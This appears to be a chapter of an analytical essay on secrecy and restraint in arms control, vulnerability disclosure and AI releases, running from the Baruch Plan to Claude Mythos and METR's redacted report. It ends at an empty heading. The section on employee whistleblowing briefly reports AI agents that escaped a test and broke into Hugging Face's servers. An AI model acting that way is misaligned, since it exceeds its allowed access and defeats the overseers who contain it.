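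Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough. Stalin would have seen any inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington as a mortal threat, because they might have located targets for an American attack, which several US generals openly favoured. He was also committed to building his own bomb, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs. The two governments were quarrelling over Europe and Iran, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would have saved the plan.

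This makes the Baruch Plan weaker evidence for Coe and Vaynman's argument than it first appears. Inspections carried a severe risk of exposure, but even inspectors who leaked nothing would not have removed Stalin's main objection, which was that the Americans already knew how to build a bomb and his scientists did not. Nobody offered him the large concession he would have needed to accept that disadvantage permanently.

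### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans its members from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. They may keep pathogens for peaceful or protective purposes, such as making vaccines. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

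Inspection would have been difficult in any case, because drug companies and weapons programmes use similar equipment and a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock in days. Inspectors would have had to look closely at many laboratories, including those of drug companies with trade secrets and armies with secret defences.

Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that rivals in this position will not sign a treaty. These rivals did sign one, probably because the United States was giving up little that it still wanted. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers considered them unreliable in battle and the country had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. A government that gives up little and has another deterrent can accept a high risk that others will cheat.

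The Soviet Union cheated almost immediately. By 1974 it had created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. Some of its staff did make them, but Biopreparat also hid a vast weapons programme that ran alongside the army's own laboratories. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people, including the virologists at Vector.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States suspected an accident at a weapons plant and demanded an explanation, but had no right to send anyone to look. Several Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson and his colleagues visited the city and found that most of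 the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the release.

Outsiders needed 13 years to establish the cause of dozens of deaths in a large city, and they would have had even less chance of identifying a weapons laboratory that had no accidents. The best information came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western governments had imagined. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992.

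Pasechnik's account led to some improvised inspections. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and a Soviet team that included Alibek toured American sites that December. Alibek later wrote that he had long believed in a secret American programme, and that the visit convinced him there wasn't one. That mistaken belief was part of the reason he had helped run the illegal Soviet programme. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits in 1992, but these ended within a few years because Russia would not open its military laboratories.

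The United States had secrets of its own. In 1991 the American government opposed stronger monitoring "primarily to protect its own biodefense program", according to a history of the Soviet programme by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted by Coe and Vaynman. It had already learned about Biopreparat by then, which gave it a very strong reason to want inspections in Russia.

Negotiators nevertheless spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added checks to the convention. Members would have declared their most relevant laboratories and accepted visits to some of them, and could have requested an investigation if they suspected a violation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger defence and business secrets.

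Supporters replied that even imperfect checks would make cheating riskier. That seems right, but a government that thinks most cheating would go undetected has little reason to expose its own laboratories. Weeks later, *The New York Times* reported several secret American biodefence projects. In one, the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. American officials considered this work defensive and legal, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed.

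The negotiations never recovered, and members did not agree to reopen the subject of verification until December 2022. The convention may still have done some good by making biological weapons disreputable, since no government today admits to having them. This effect is hard to measure, because outsiders cannot tell a member that obeys from one that hides its programme well.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

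The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, has one of the most thorough inspection systems of any arms treaty. Each member must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them, then destroy them while inspectors watch. Members also declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors visit some of these. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague.

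To get this far, negotiators had to resolve the same conflict that blocked the biological protocol. The Soviet Union at first insisted that inspections be voluntary, and began to change its position only in the mid-1980s. The American government was divided. In 1984 the office of the defence secretary wanted inspectors to have "unimpeded" access to all military and government-owned facilities. The State Department, the military chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected that this would expose unrelated American secrets to the Soviet Union, and that the United States should not propose rules it could not accept itself.

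The final treaty lets a member demand an inspection almost anywhere at short notice, within limits that negotiators called managed access. The inspected state may cover equipment, lock away papers and restrict which rooms inspectors enter, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer their concerns by other means. Like the sensor at the missile factory, these limits reduce how many secrets a state must reveal for a given chance of detecting violations. No member has ever demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows how well one would work against a state determined to cheat.

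Chemical weapons are also easier to check than biological ones, because an army needs them by the ton and cannot grow a new stock from a sample.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last of the declared stock, which was American, in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Few disarmament treaties have achieved anything comparable. The treaty did not cause all of this destruction, since Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the ageing American stock in 1985. It more clearly helped by showing each side that the other was destroying its weapons too.

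Inspectors can only supervise the destruction of chemical weapons that a government declares. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent from a group developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

Syria cheated on a larger scale. In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Threatened with American air strikes and encouraged by Russia, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had removed them all by the following summer. But investigators for the United Nations and the OPCW later found that Syrian forces had kept using chlorine as a weapon and had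 used sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

In Syria, inspection worked better than enforcement. From 2014 onwards, OPCW staff found gaps in Syria's declaration, and investigators identified who was responsible for several attacks. Russia then used its veto in November 2017 to end the joint investigation. OPCW members gave the organisation the power to assign blame, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States and its allies also bombed Syrian targets twice, but Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in his chemical weapons programme, several times the number he had declared.

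If the penalty for getting caught in the earlier illustration were 0.1 instead of 1, the required chance of detection would rise from 75% to 97%, which no real inspectors could guarantee. Coe and Vaynman assume that the other side will respond once it detects cheating, but Assad had good reason to expect protection.

The Syrian case is also relevant to Baruch's dispute over the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with critics at the time who thought the veto irrelevant, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could do little except threaten war, with or without a vote. That is convincing for great powers, but the veto can matter a good deal when the violator is a smaller state with a powerful ally.

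### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Baruch asked the Soviet Union to give up its chance of a bomb for very little in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, offered more. It recognised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. Other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, and some assurance that their neighbours would also go without the bomb.

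These benefits make inspections easier to accept, as in the last row of the table. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules reinforce the bargain.

Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. The treaty doesn't fully explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons, because many never wanted them and others relied on American protection. Non-nuclear members complain, with some justice, that the five recognised nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm.

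The inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium, which fits Coe and Vaynman's theory. The plants that make bomb material are few, large and often civilian. Turning the material into a weapon takes less space and may happen on a military base, where inspectors would also see much that is unrelated to it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden at undeclared sites, and many countries have since agreed to give the agency wider access.

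The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set similar limits on inspection. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Critics considered this a serious gap. Coe and Vaynman answered that easy access to those bases might have helped the United States choose targets, so Iran would probably have refused a stricter agreement.

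The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including enrichment plants that the agency's inspectors had visited for years. Western intelligence services already knew where these plants were, so the inspections may not have helped the attackers much. Iran nevertheless suspended its cooperation with the agency within two weeks.

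## Telling some people before others: security flaws and AI capabilities

Iran had reason to fear that outsiders who learned about its enrichment plants would use the knowledge to attack them. A software company with a flaw in its product faces a similar danger, but it usually wants the person who found the flaw to tell it everything. The company and the finder then have to decide who else to tell, and when.

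Most of them settle this through coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company or group that maintains the software, and sets a deadline. The deadline is usually 90 days, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. The vendor writes and releases a patch, an update that removes the flaw. The researcher then publishes the details, so that users see why they need the patch and other programmers can avoid the same mistake. If the deadline passes without a patch, the researcher may publish anyway.

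Without the threat of publication, some vendors would leave flaws unfixed for years. But a fixed deadline can hurt users. In January 2015 Google refused to wait for Microsoft and published details of a Windows flaw two days before the patch was due.

### The DNS flaw of 2008

Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A server that looks up an address stores the answer for a while. If an attacker could get the server to accept a forged answer before the real one arrived, everyone who relied on that server could be sent to a fake bank or email site. The server accepted a forgery only if it carried the same transaction number as the question, but there were only 65,536 possible numbers. An attacker who guessed wrong had to wait until the stored answer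 expired before trying again. Kaminsky realised that an attacker could avoid the wait by asking about endless invented names, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com, because each one allowed a new guess.

The weakness was in the system's design, so many vendors' products had it. Several vendors met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March to plan a fix. CERT, an American centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, then contacted about 150 vendors. It first sent a survey without details, then a second message with the technical explanation. Microsoft, Cisco, Sun and others released their patches together on 8 July.

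The patch made the flaw much harder to exploit but didn't remove it. Patched servers sent each question from a randomly chosen port, a numbered channel on the computer, so a forger had to guess the port as well. With roughly 16,000 ports to choose from, the number of combinations rose from 65,536 to about a billion, and an attack that had taken ten seconds would take about two days. Kaminsky estimated it would take hours, days or weeks, according to Duo's *The Great DNS Vulnerability of 2008 by Dan Kaminsky*.

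Kaminsky wanted to keep the details secret for another month, until his talk at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August, so that users could install the patch. They stayed secret for only 13 days. On 21 July Halvar Flake, an expert at working out how software functions, published a guess on his blog. Matasano, a security firm that knew the details, then posted a confirmation, eWeek reported. The firm took the post down, but too late to keep the details secret. CircleID's timeline lists attack code on 23 July and the first possible attacks five days later.

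In *The DNS Vulnerability*, Schneier wrote that too many people knew about the flaw for it to stay secret, and that he was amazed the secret had lasted so long. He had no doubt that criminals already knew about it. The patch was also a clue, since anyone could see that it randomised ports.

The more surprising success was that the vendors kept the secret for 99 days before the patch. If 150 groups each had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 78%. That overstates the risk here, because not all the vendors had the details for the whole period. They also had a strong reason to stay quiet, since a leak would have exposed their own customers. Kaminsky said that most of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had protected their systems by the time of his talk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internet security flaw described as worst in 10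 years* (2008). Smaller organisations tend to patch more slowly, and the early leak probably hurt them most.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Some flaws take much longer to fix. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. Researchers found that this leaves traces that a malicious program can use to read passwords and other secrets. On 1 June 2017 Google told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws, now known as Spectre and Meltdown. The companies planned to wait more than seven months, until 9 January 2018, to announce the flaws because the fixes involved processors, operating systems, browsers and cloud services.

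The companies announced the flaws on 3 January, six days earlier than planned. Programmers who work on Linux, an operating system whose code is public, had to make their fix in the open. Outsiders noticed a large, urgent and poorly explained change, and the press worked out roughly what it was for.

A long embargo also makes the choice of whom to tell more important. Intel warned some large customers, while the US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws from the public announcement. Smaller cloud companies could start repairs only after everyone, including attackers, knew about the flaws.

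Even seven months is brief compared with the secrecy around nuclear weapons. Coordinated disclosure can be short because the secret loses most of its value once users have the patch. Szilard could not have told his colleagues when it would be safe to publish, because no equivalent of a patch could protect a city against an atomic bomb. Nearly everyone involved in coordinated disclosure also wants the same thing. The vendor avoids a disaster, users stay safe, and the researcher still gets the credit, much as Weisskopf's 1939 plan would have let physicists keep theirs. This is close to the stag hunt described earlier.

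### Does publication help defenders in AI?

AI researchers borrowed this reasoning in 2019, when they began to argue over whether to publish models that could write fake news. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe argue that it often doesn't apply to AI. A programmer can usually patch a software flaw within weeks and send the patch to millions of computers. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice. Nobody can patch that habit, and people would lose something useful if they stopped trusting familiar voices.

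Several researchers disagreed. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recreated OpenAI's GPT-2 language model to show that a malicious group could too, which would make withholding it futile. The reply is that publication helps some attackers more than others. It adds little for a government with its own AI experts, or for someone who can't use the work at all. It most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a discovery but could not have made it.

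Another objection is that defenders need access to the models to learn how to detect their output. A team at the University of Washington built a fake-news generator called Grover partly for this purpose. However, an attacker can discard any article the detector catches, and the Grover team found that the remaining articles were harder to detect. Detection can also be impractical, since a telephone company might have to monitor everybody's calls to catch cloned voices.

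Researchers also say that if they don't publish, someone else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher should set this aside and ask what decision the whole field ought to make. That is sensible advice for setting a common rule, but a researcher acting alone may gain very little by waiting, because others may still publish.

Their conclusion was tentative in 2020, and it now looks right for some misuses and doubtful for others. It fits biology well, because a new vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software update, and some viruses have no vaccine. It fits hacking less well, because defenders can often patch a flaw that an AI model finds in a program. The older reasoning about software then applies again, provided somebody has time to write the patch.

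### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news. The company called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. By then the Brown students had released their copy, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the model, but there was no patch to wait for, and it was never clear what would make the full release safe.

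In April 2026, Anthropic limited the first release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, because it wanted defenders to use the model before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about.

The launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview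 to more partners* reports that the company later invited about 150 more organisations.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed with the restriction, partly because he expected such abilities to spread before long. If he was right, the restriction could only give defenders a head start. A company that withholds the details of a single flaw can wait until it is patched, but Anthropic had no such date on which the danger would end, because a model can keep finding new flaws.

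Those outside the programme depended on the partners to share what they learned. At first, this sharing was limited by confidentiality agreements that the partners had requested. Financial regulators pressed privately for looser terms, and Anthropic later loosened them, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

Anthropic has since released a model to the public while restricting access to its most dangerous abilities. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* explains that Claude Fable 5.1, available to the public since 1 September 2026, is the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1. The public version declines high-risk requests about hacking and biology or passes them to other models, while vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards.

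### When flaws arrive faster than patches

Anthropic also uses its models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms check the findings and notify the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about one in eight. The backlog is large, even though some of the remaining flaws were still within their deadlines and maintainers may have fixed some without telling Anthropic.

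The backlog makes the 90-day deadline awkward. If Anthropic publishes on time, attackers may get instructions for thousands of unpatched flaws. If it waits, maintainers learn that the deadline isn't firm, and users remain unaware of flaws that attackers with similar models might find. The security company VulnCheck earlier counted ten findings that Anthropic had not revealed even though the deadline had passed, and complained that Anthropic's policy seemed contradictory. OpenAI's own policy, published in June 2025, left timelines open-ended by default. That may be easier on overworked volunteers, but it removes some of the pressure that makes coordinated disclosure work.

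### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a flaw in HAWK that no small update could fix. HAWK was a method of signing digital messages that its designers hoped would become a US standard resistant to quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Working with one Anthropic researcher, Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work needed to recover a secret key in the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

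Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the attack and arranged for it to be announced on the US standards agency's mailing list at the same time. Anthropic had its own reasons to consult the government, unlike the cryptographers whom the National Security Agency had pressed to show it their papers early.

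Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the delay mainly gave its designers time to examine the result before they had to respond publicly. They withdrew HAWK from the competition because the larger keys it would now need made it uncompetitive. The flaw might not have stayed secret much longer anyway. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later the same week, and one researcher thought his own earlier work had been only a modest step short of the result.

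A similar flaw in encryption that people already use would be far more serious. Banks, browser makers and governments might need years to replace the encryption, and too many people would have to know about the flaw for it to stay secret. Anthropic asks what researchers should do in that case but does not answer.

### Secrets that outsiders need to check

Shevlane and Dafoe noted that openness also lets the public see what AI laboratories are working on. As companies publish less, outsiders find it harder to judge whether the companies' safety claims are true.

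METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic gave it extensive internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could remove confidential information before publication, and METR could disclose the removals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it had removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

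The access was still valuable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public documents would have struggled to make that judgement, though this also means readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

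A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chairman, replied the same day and asked to see the report in confidence by 11 December. He wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI firms put competition before public safety.

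Anthropic's safety reason has some merit, because AI might advance faster everywhere if rivals copied its methods. But secrecy also protects the company's commercial lead, and White's letter gives both reasons. Outsiders can't tell how much each one matters without seeing the redacted passages. There is no patch or deadline after which Anthropic would have to release them.

Byrne's request is a reasonable solution, similar to Stimson's private briefing of seven congressional leaders in 1944. A few members of Parliament could examine the evidence without giving it to competitors. Anthropic would run some risk of a leak, but it has already taken that risk with METR.

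### Employees who talk to outsiders

Employees can also tell outsiders what a company leaves out, if they can do so without losing their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

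The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its interests. They also fear that how the company has talked about the dismissals has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

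Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether the rule was reasonable or the punishment fitted the breach.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI companies from punishing certain employees for reporting safety concerns. It protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that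 it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

The law also lets a company redact the safety documents it must publish, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. The company must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list.

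## Which conditions explain success and failure

In 2008 a large group of software vendors kept the DNS flaw secret for 99 days, whereas in 1939 a few physics laboratories could not agree to keep quiet about fission. Several researchers have compared cases like these to learn why some efforts succeed and others fail, usually in search of advice about AI. Vermeer compared four technologies. Matthijs Maas listed more than twenty delayed or abandoned ones in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The research group AI Impacts examined in detail three that people passed up despite large benefits. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

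Their work and the historical cases together suggest seven conditions that help secrecy or restraint to hold. Every one of them has exceptions.

| Condition | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Few parties can do the work | Seven nuclear suppliers agreed on export rules | Few laboratories could measure fission neutrons in 1939, but Joliot's refusal was enough |
| They share a view of the danger | Biologists almost all oppose creating mirror life | Fouchier joined the 2012 bird flu pause, though he later put the risk close to zero |
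| Everyone must pass through one gate | Nearly every important American physics paper went through Tate's office | America and Britain held most of the world's rich uranium ore, and the Soviet Union mined poorer ore |
| Those who hold back get something in return | The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers peaceful nuclear technology | The 1939 plan protected physicists' credit, and Joliot still refused |
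| Others can see violations | Satellites could count the missile silos limited by SALT I | Inspectors caught Syria, and Russia shielded it |
| Going ahead promises little profit | The United States gave up biological weapons it considered unreliable | Italy gave up nuclear power despite its economic value |
| An institution outlasts the first alarm | NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines have lasted half a century | The Biological Weapons Convention was in force while Biopreparat grew |

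### How the conditions work together

A strong condition can make up for a weak one. Let *G* be what a party expects to gain by going ahead while the others hold back, *R* its reward for holding back, *d* the chance that the others catch it, and *P* the penalty if they do. Holding back pays when

*G* < *R* + *dP*.

If *G* is 3, *R* is 1 and *P* is 4, the chance of detection has to be above one half. If the penalty, *P*, is only 1, even certain detection isn't enough, as was roughly the case with Syria. If *G* is close to zero, as it is for mirror life today, no monitoring is needed.

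The remaining conditions affect the same quantities. A gate lowers *G* because a party that can't buy the uranium or publish the paper gains little by trying. A shared view of the danger also lowers *G*, because a party that expects the technology to cause a disaster doesn't expect to profit from it. A lasting institution keeps the reward and the penalty credible for years. The number of capable parties matters because the inequality has to hold for all of them, including the one with the most to gain.

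### Profit, and who collects it

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but gave it up because they worried it would harm others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises three of these cases, which Jeffrey Heninger investigated.

Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most research into geoengineering, which here means spreading particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules made it about ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by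 more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

Korzekwa doubts that these sums show people can resist a very valuable technology, mainly because it is unclear who could have collected the money. Nobody can charge the world for cooler weather, and Pfizer might not have earned much more by finishing its vaccine a month earlier. *G* was enormous for society but may have been quite small for the people who had to decide. Nuclear power is a better exception to the profit condition, because replacing coal with it could save tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States alone, though much of the benefit would be cleaner air, which a power company cannot sell. Korzekwa expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of geoengineering or nuclear power, so these cases are weak grounds for optimism about AI.

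Some conditions help explain why restraint lasts once it has begun. People blame regulators for approving harmful technologies but rarely for blocking useful ones. Restraint can also keep a technology unattractive. Nuclear plants got cheaper to build as builders gained experience until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants they could learn from and costs began to rise. Opponents of geoengineering experiments object that nobody has shown the experiments to be safe, but showing this would require running some.

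A strong scientific taboo can depend on very few people. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, published a paper on cooling the planet with particles, which was then taboo. Within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

The conditions that stop a dangerous technology can stop a useful one just as well, so successful restraint is not necessarily wise. Earlier vaccines would have saved many thousands of lives, and Korzekwa thinks public support for the present nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken".

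### Single owners and physical gates

Maas finds that people have given up technologies more readily when development would be long and uncertain, the intermediate steps would make no money, one institution owned the project, and the public disliked it. Single ownership matters because it leaves no competitor to carry on after a cancellation, as when a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. In 2022 Maas thought these features were weak or missing in AI, which was fair then and is truer now that several companies earn large revenues from each new model.

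Vermeer's comparison of four technologies supports the view that governments can restrict a technology more easily when it depends on physical assets they can control. Encryption is the only one of the four that he rates as having no such assets, and government controls on it failed most clearly. But encryption was also cheap to develop and in great commercial demand, and four technologies are too few to show which difference mattered.

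Embryo editing fits this explanation poorly, because He Jiankui went ahead even though governments already regulate the laboratories, clinics and patients involved. Vermeer attributes the contrast with Asilomar to the subject under discussion. The biologists of 1975 were a fairly small group discussing narrow questions of laboratory safety that evidence could help to settle. Embryo editing raised ethical questions, involved more people and attracted more money. This suggests that a group should agree on a limited technical rule while it can, even if larger questions stay open. Asilomar's critics would answer that this approach left biological weapons off the agenda.

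### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

People who oppose restraint often make an argument that seems to override all seven conditions. If a rival will build the technology regardless, holding back achieves nothing except defeat. The argument needs four premises:

1. A rival is able to build it.
2. The rival is willing to build it.
3. Our restraint would not change the rival's mind.
4. Letting the rival get there first would be worse than building it ourselves.

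People tend to argue for the premise that is easiest to defend and assume the others. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the rival is able, a 60% chance that an able rival is willing, and a 75% chance that a willing rival would ignore our restraint. Each premise is more likely true than not, but the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75, or 36%.

A 36% chance can still justify building if a rival building first would be terrible enough. Judge Warren reasoned the same way about the hydrogen bomb article. Both arguments are weak because a large enough imagined disaster can justify almost anything. The comparison also has to include the danger that building creates, which exists whether or not the rival does.

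Both sides can make this argument. If each starts building because it fears the other will, both fears come true.

### A race against Germany

Fear of a German bomb drove the first British work and later started the Manhattan Project, as Wellerstein (2015) recounts in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* The fear was reasonable. HistoryNet points to Germany's early start and to how quickly the Germans rebuilt a Norwegian heavy water plant after an Allied raid damaged it. Nobody needed convincing that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would be worse than an American one.

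Germany was not willing to make the effort a bomb required. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never organised a large industrial programme. In November 1944 a team led by the physicist Samuel Goudsmit found documents in Strasbourg that confirmed this. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, Goudsmit later noted that the discovery came eight months before the first American test.

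The Americans spent about two years racing to build an atomic bomb without a competitor, and hardly anyone except Rotblat left the project when they found out. The scientists of 1941 could not have known this, and even a modest chance of a German bomb probably justified an urgent programme. The lack of any plan to reconsider the programme if that chance disappeared is harder to defend.

### The missile gap

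American officials misjudged a rival again in the late 1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Politicians, including John F. Kennedy, soon warned that the Soviet Union was opening a "missile gap".

The figures below come mainly from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* and from intelligence documents published by the U.S. Department of State. The actual figure for 1961 comes from Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

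| Date | Who made the estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 500 by 1960 |
| Late 1957 | CIA | 100 by 1960 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | 36 by the end of 1960 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | About 50 |
| | Actual number | 2 at the end of 1960, 4 in 1961 |

The United States was never behind. Its first ICBM became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one.

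Analysts had mostly estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and their readers took this for the number it would build. The Air Force stood to gain from a large Soviet threat and consistently gave the highest figures, though its motives are hard to prove. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made things worse by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". According to an internal CIA history of 1975, the mistake came from an "information gap" that spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed only in late 1961. By then, the alarm of 1957 had led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

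The Soviet Union was a dangerous rival and could certainly build ICBMs, but it was not racing ahead in them, though they were the weapon Americans feared most. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the joint estimate of September 1961, concluded that Soviet leaders had probably decided around 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first model and wait for a better one. It projected 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by the middle of 1963. It also estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of targets in Europe.

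Khrushchev's secrecy about how few missiles the Soviet Union had may have deterred an attack, but it backfired by giving the United States a reason to build more of its own.

### A rival that did cheat

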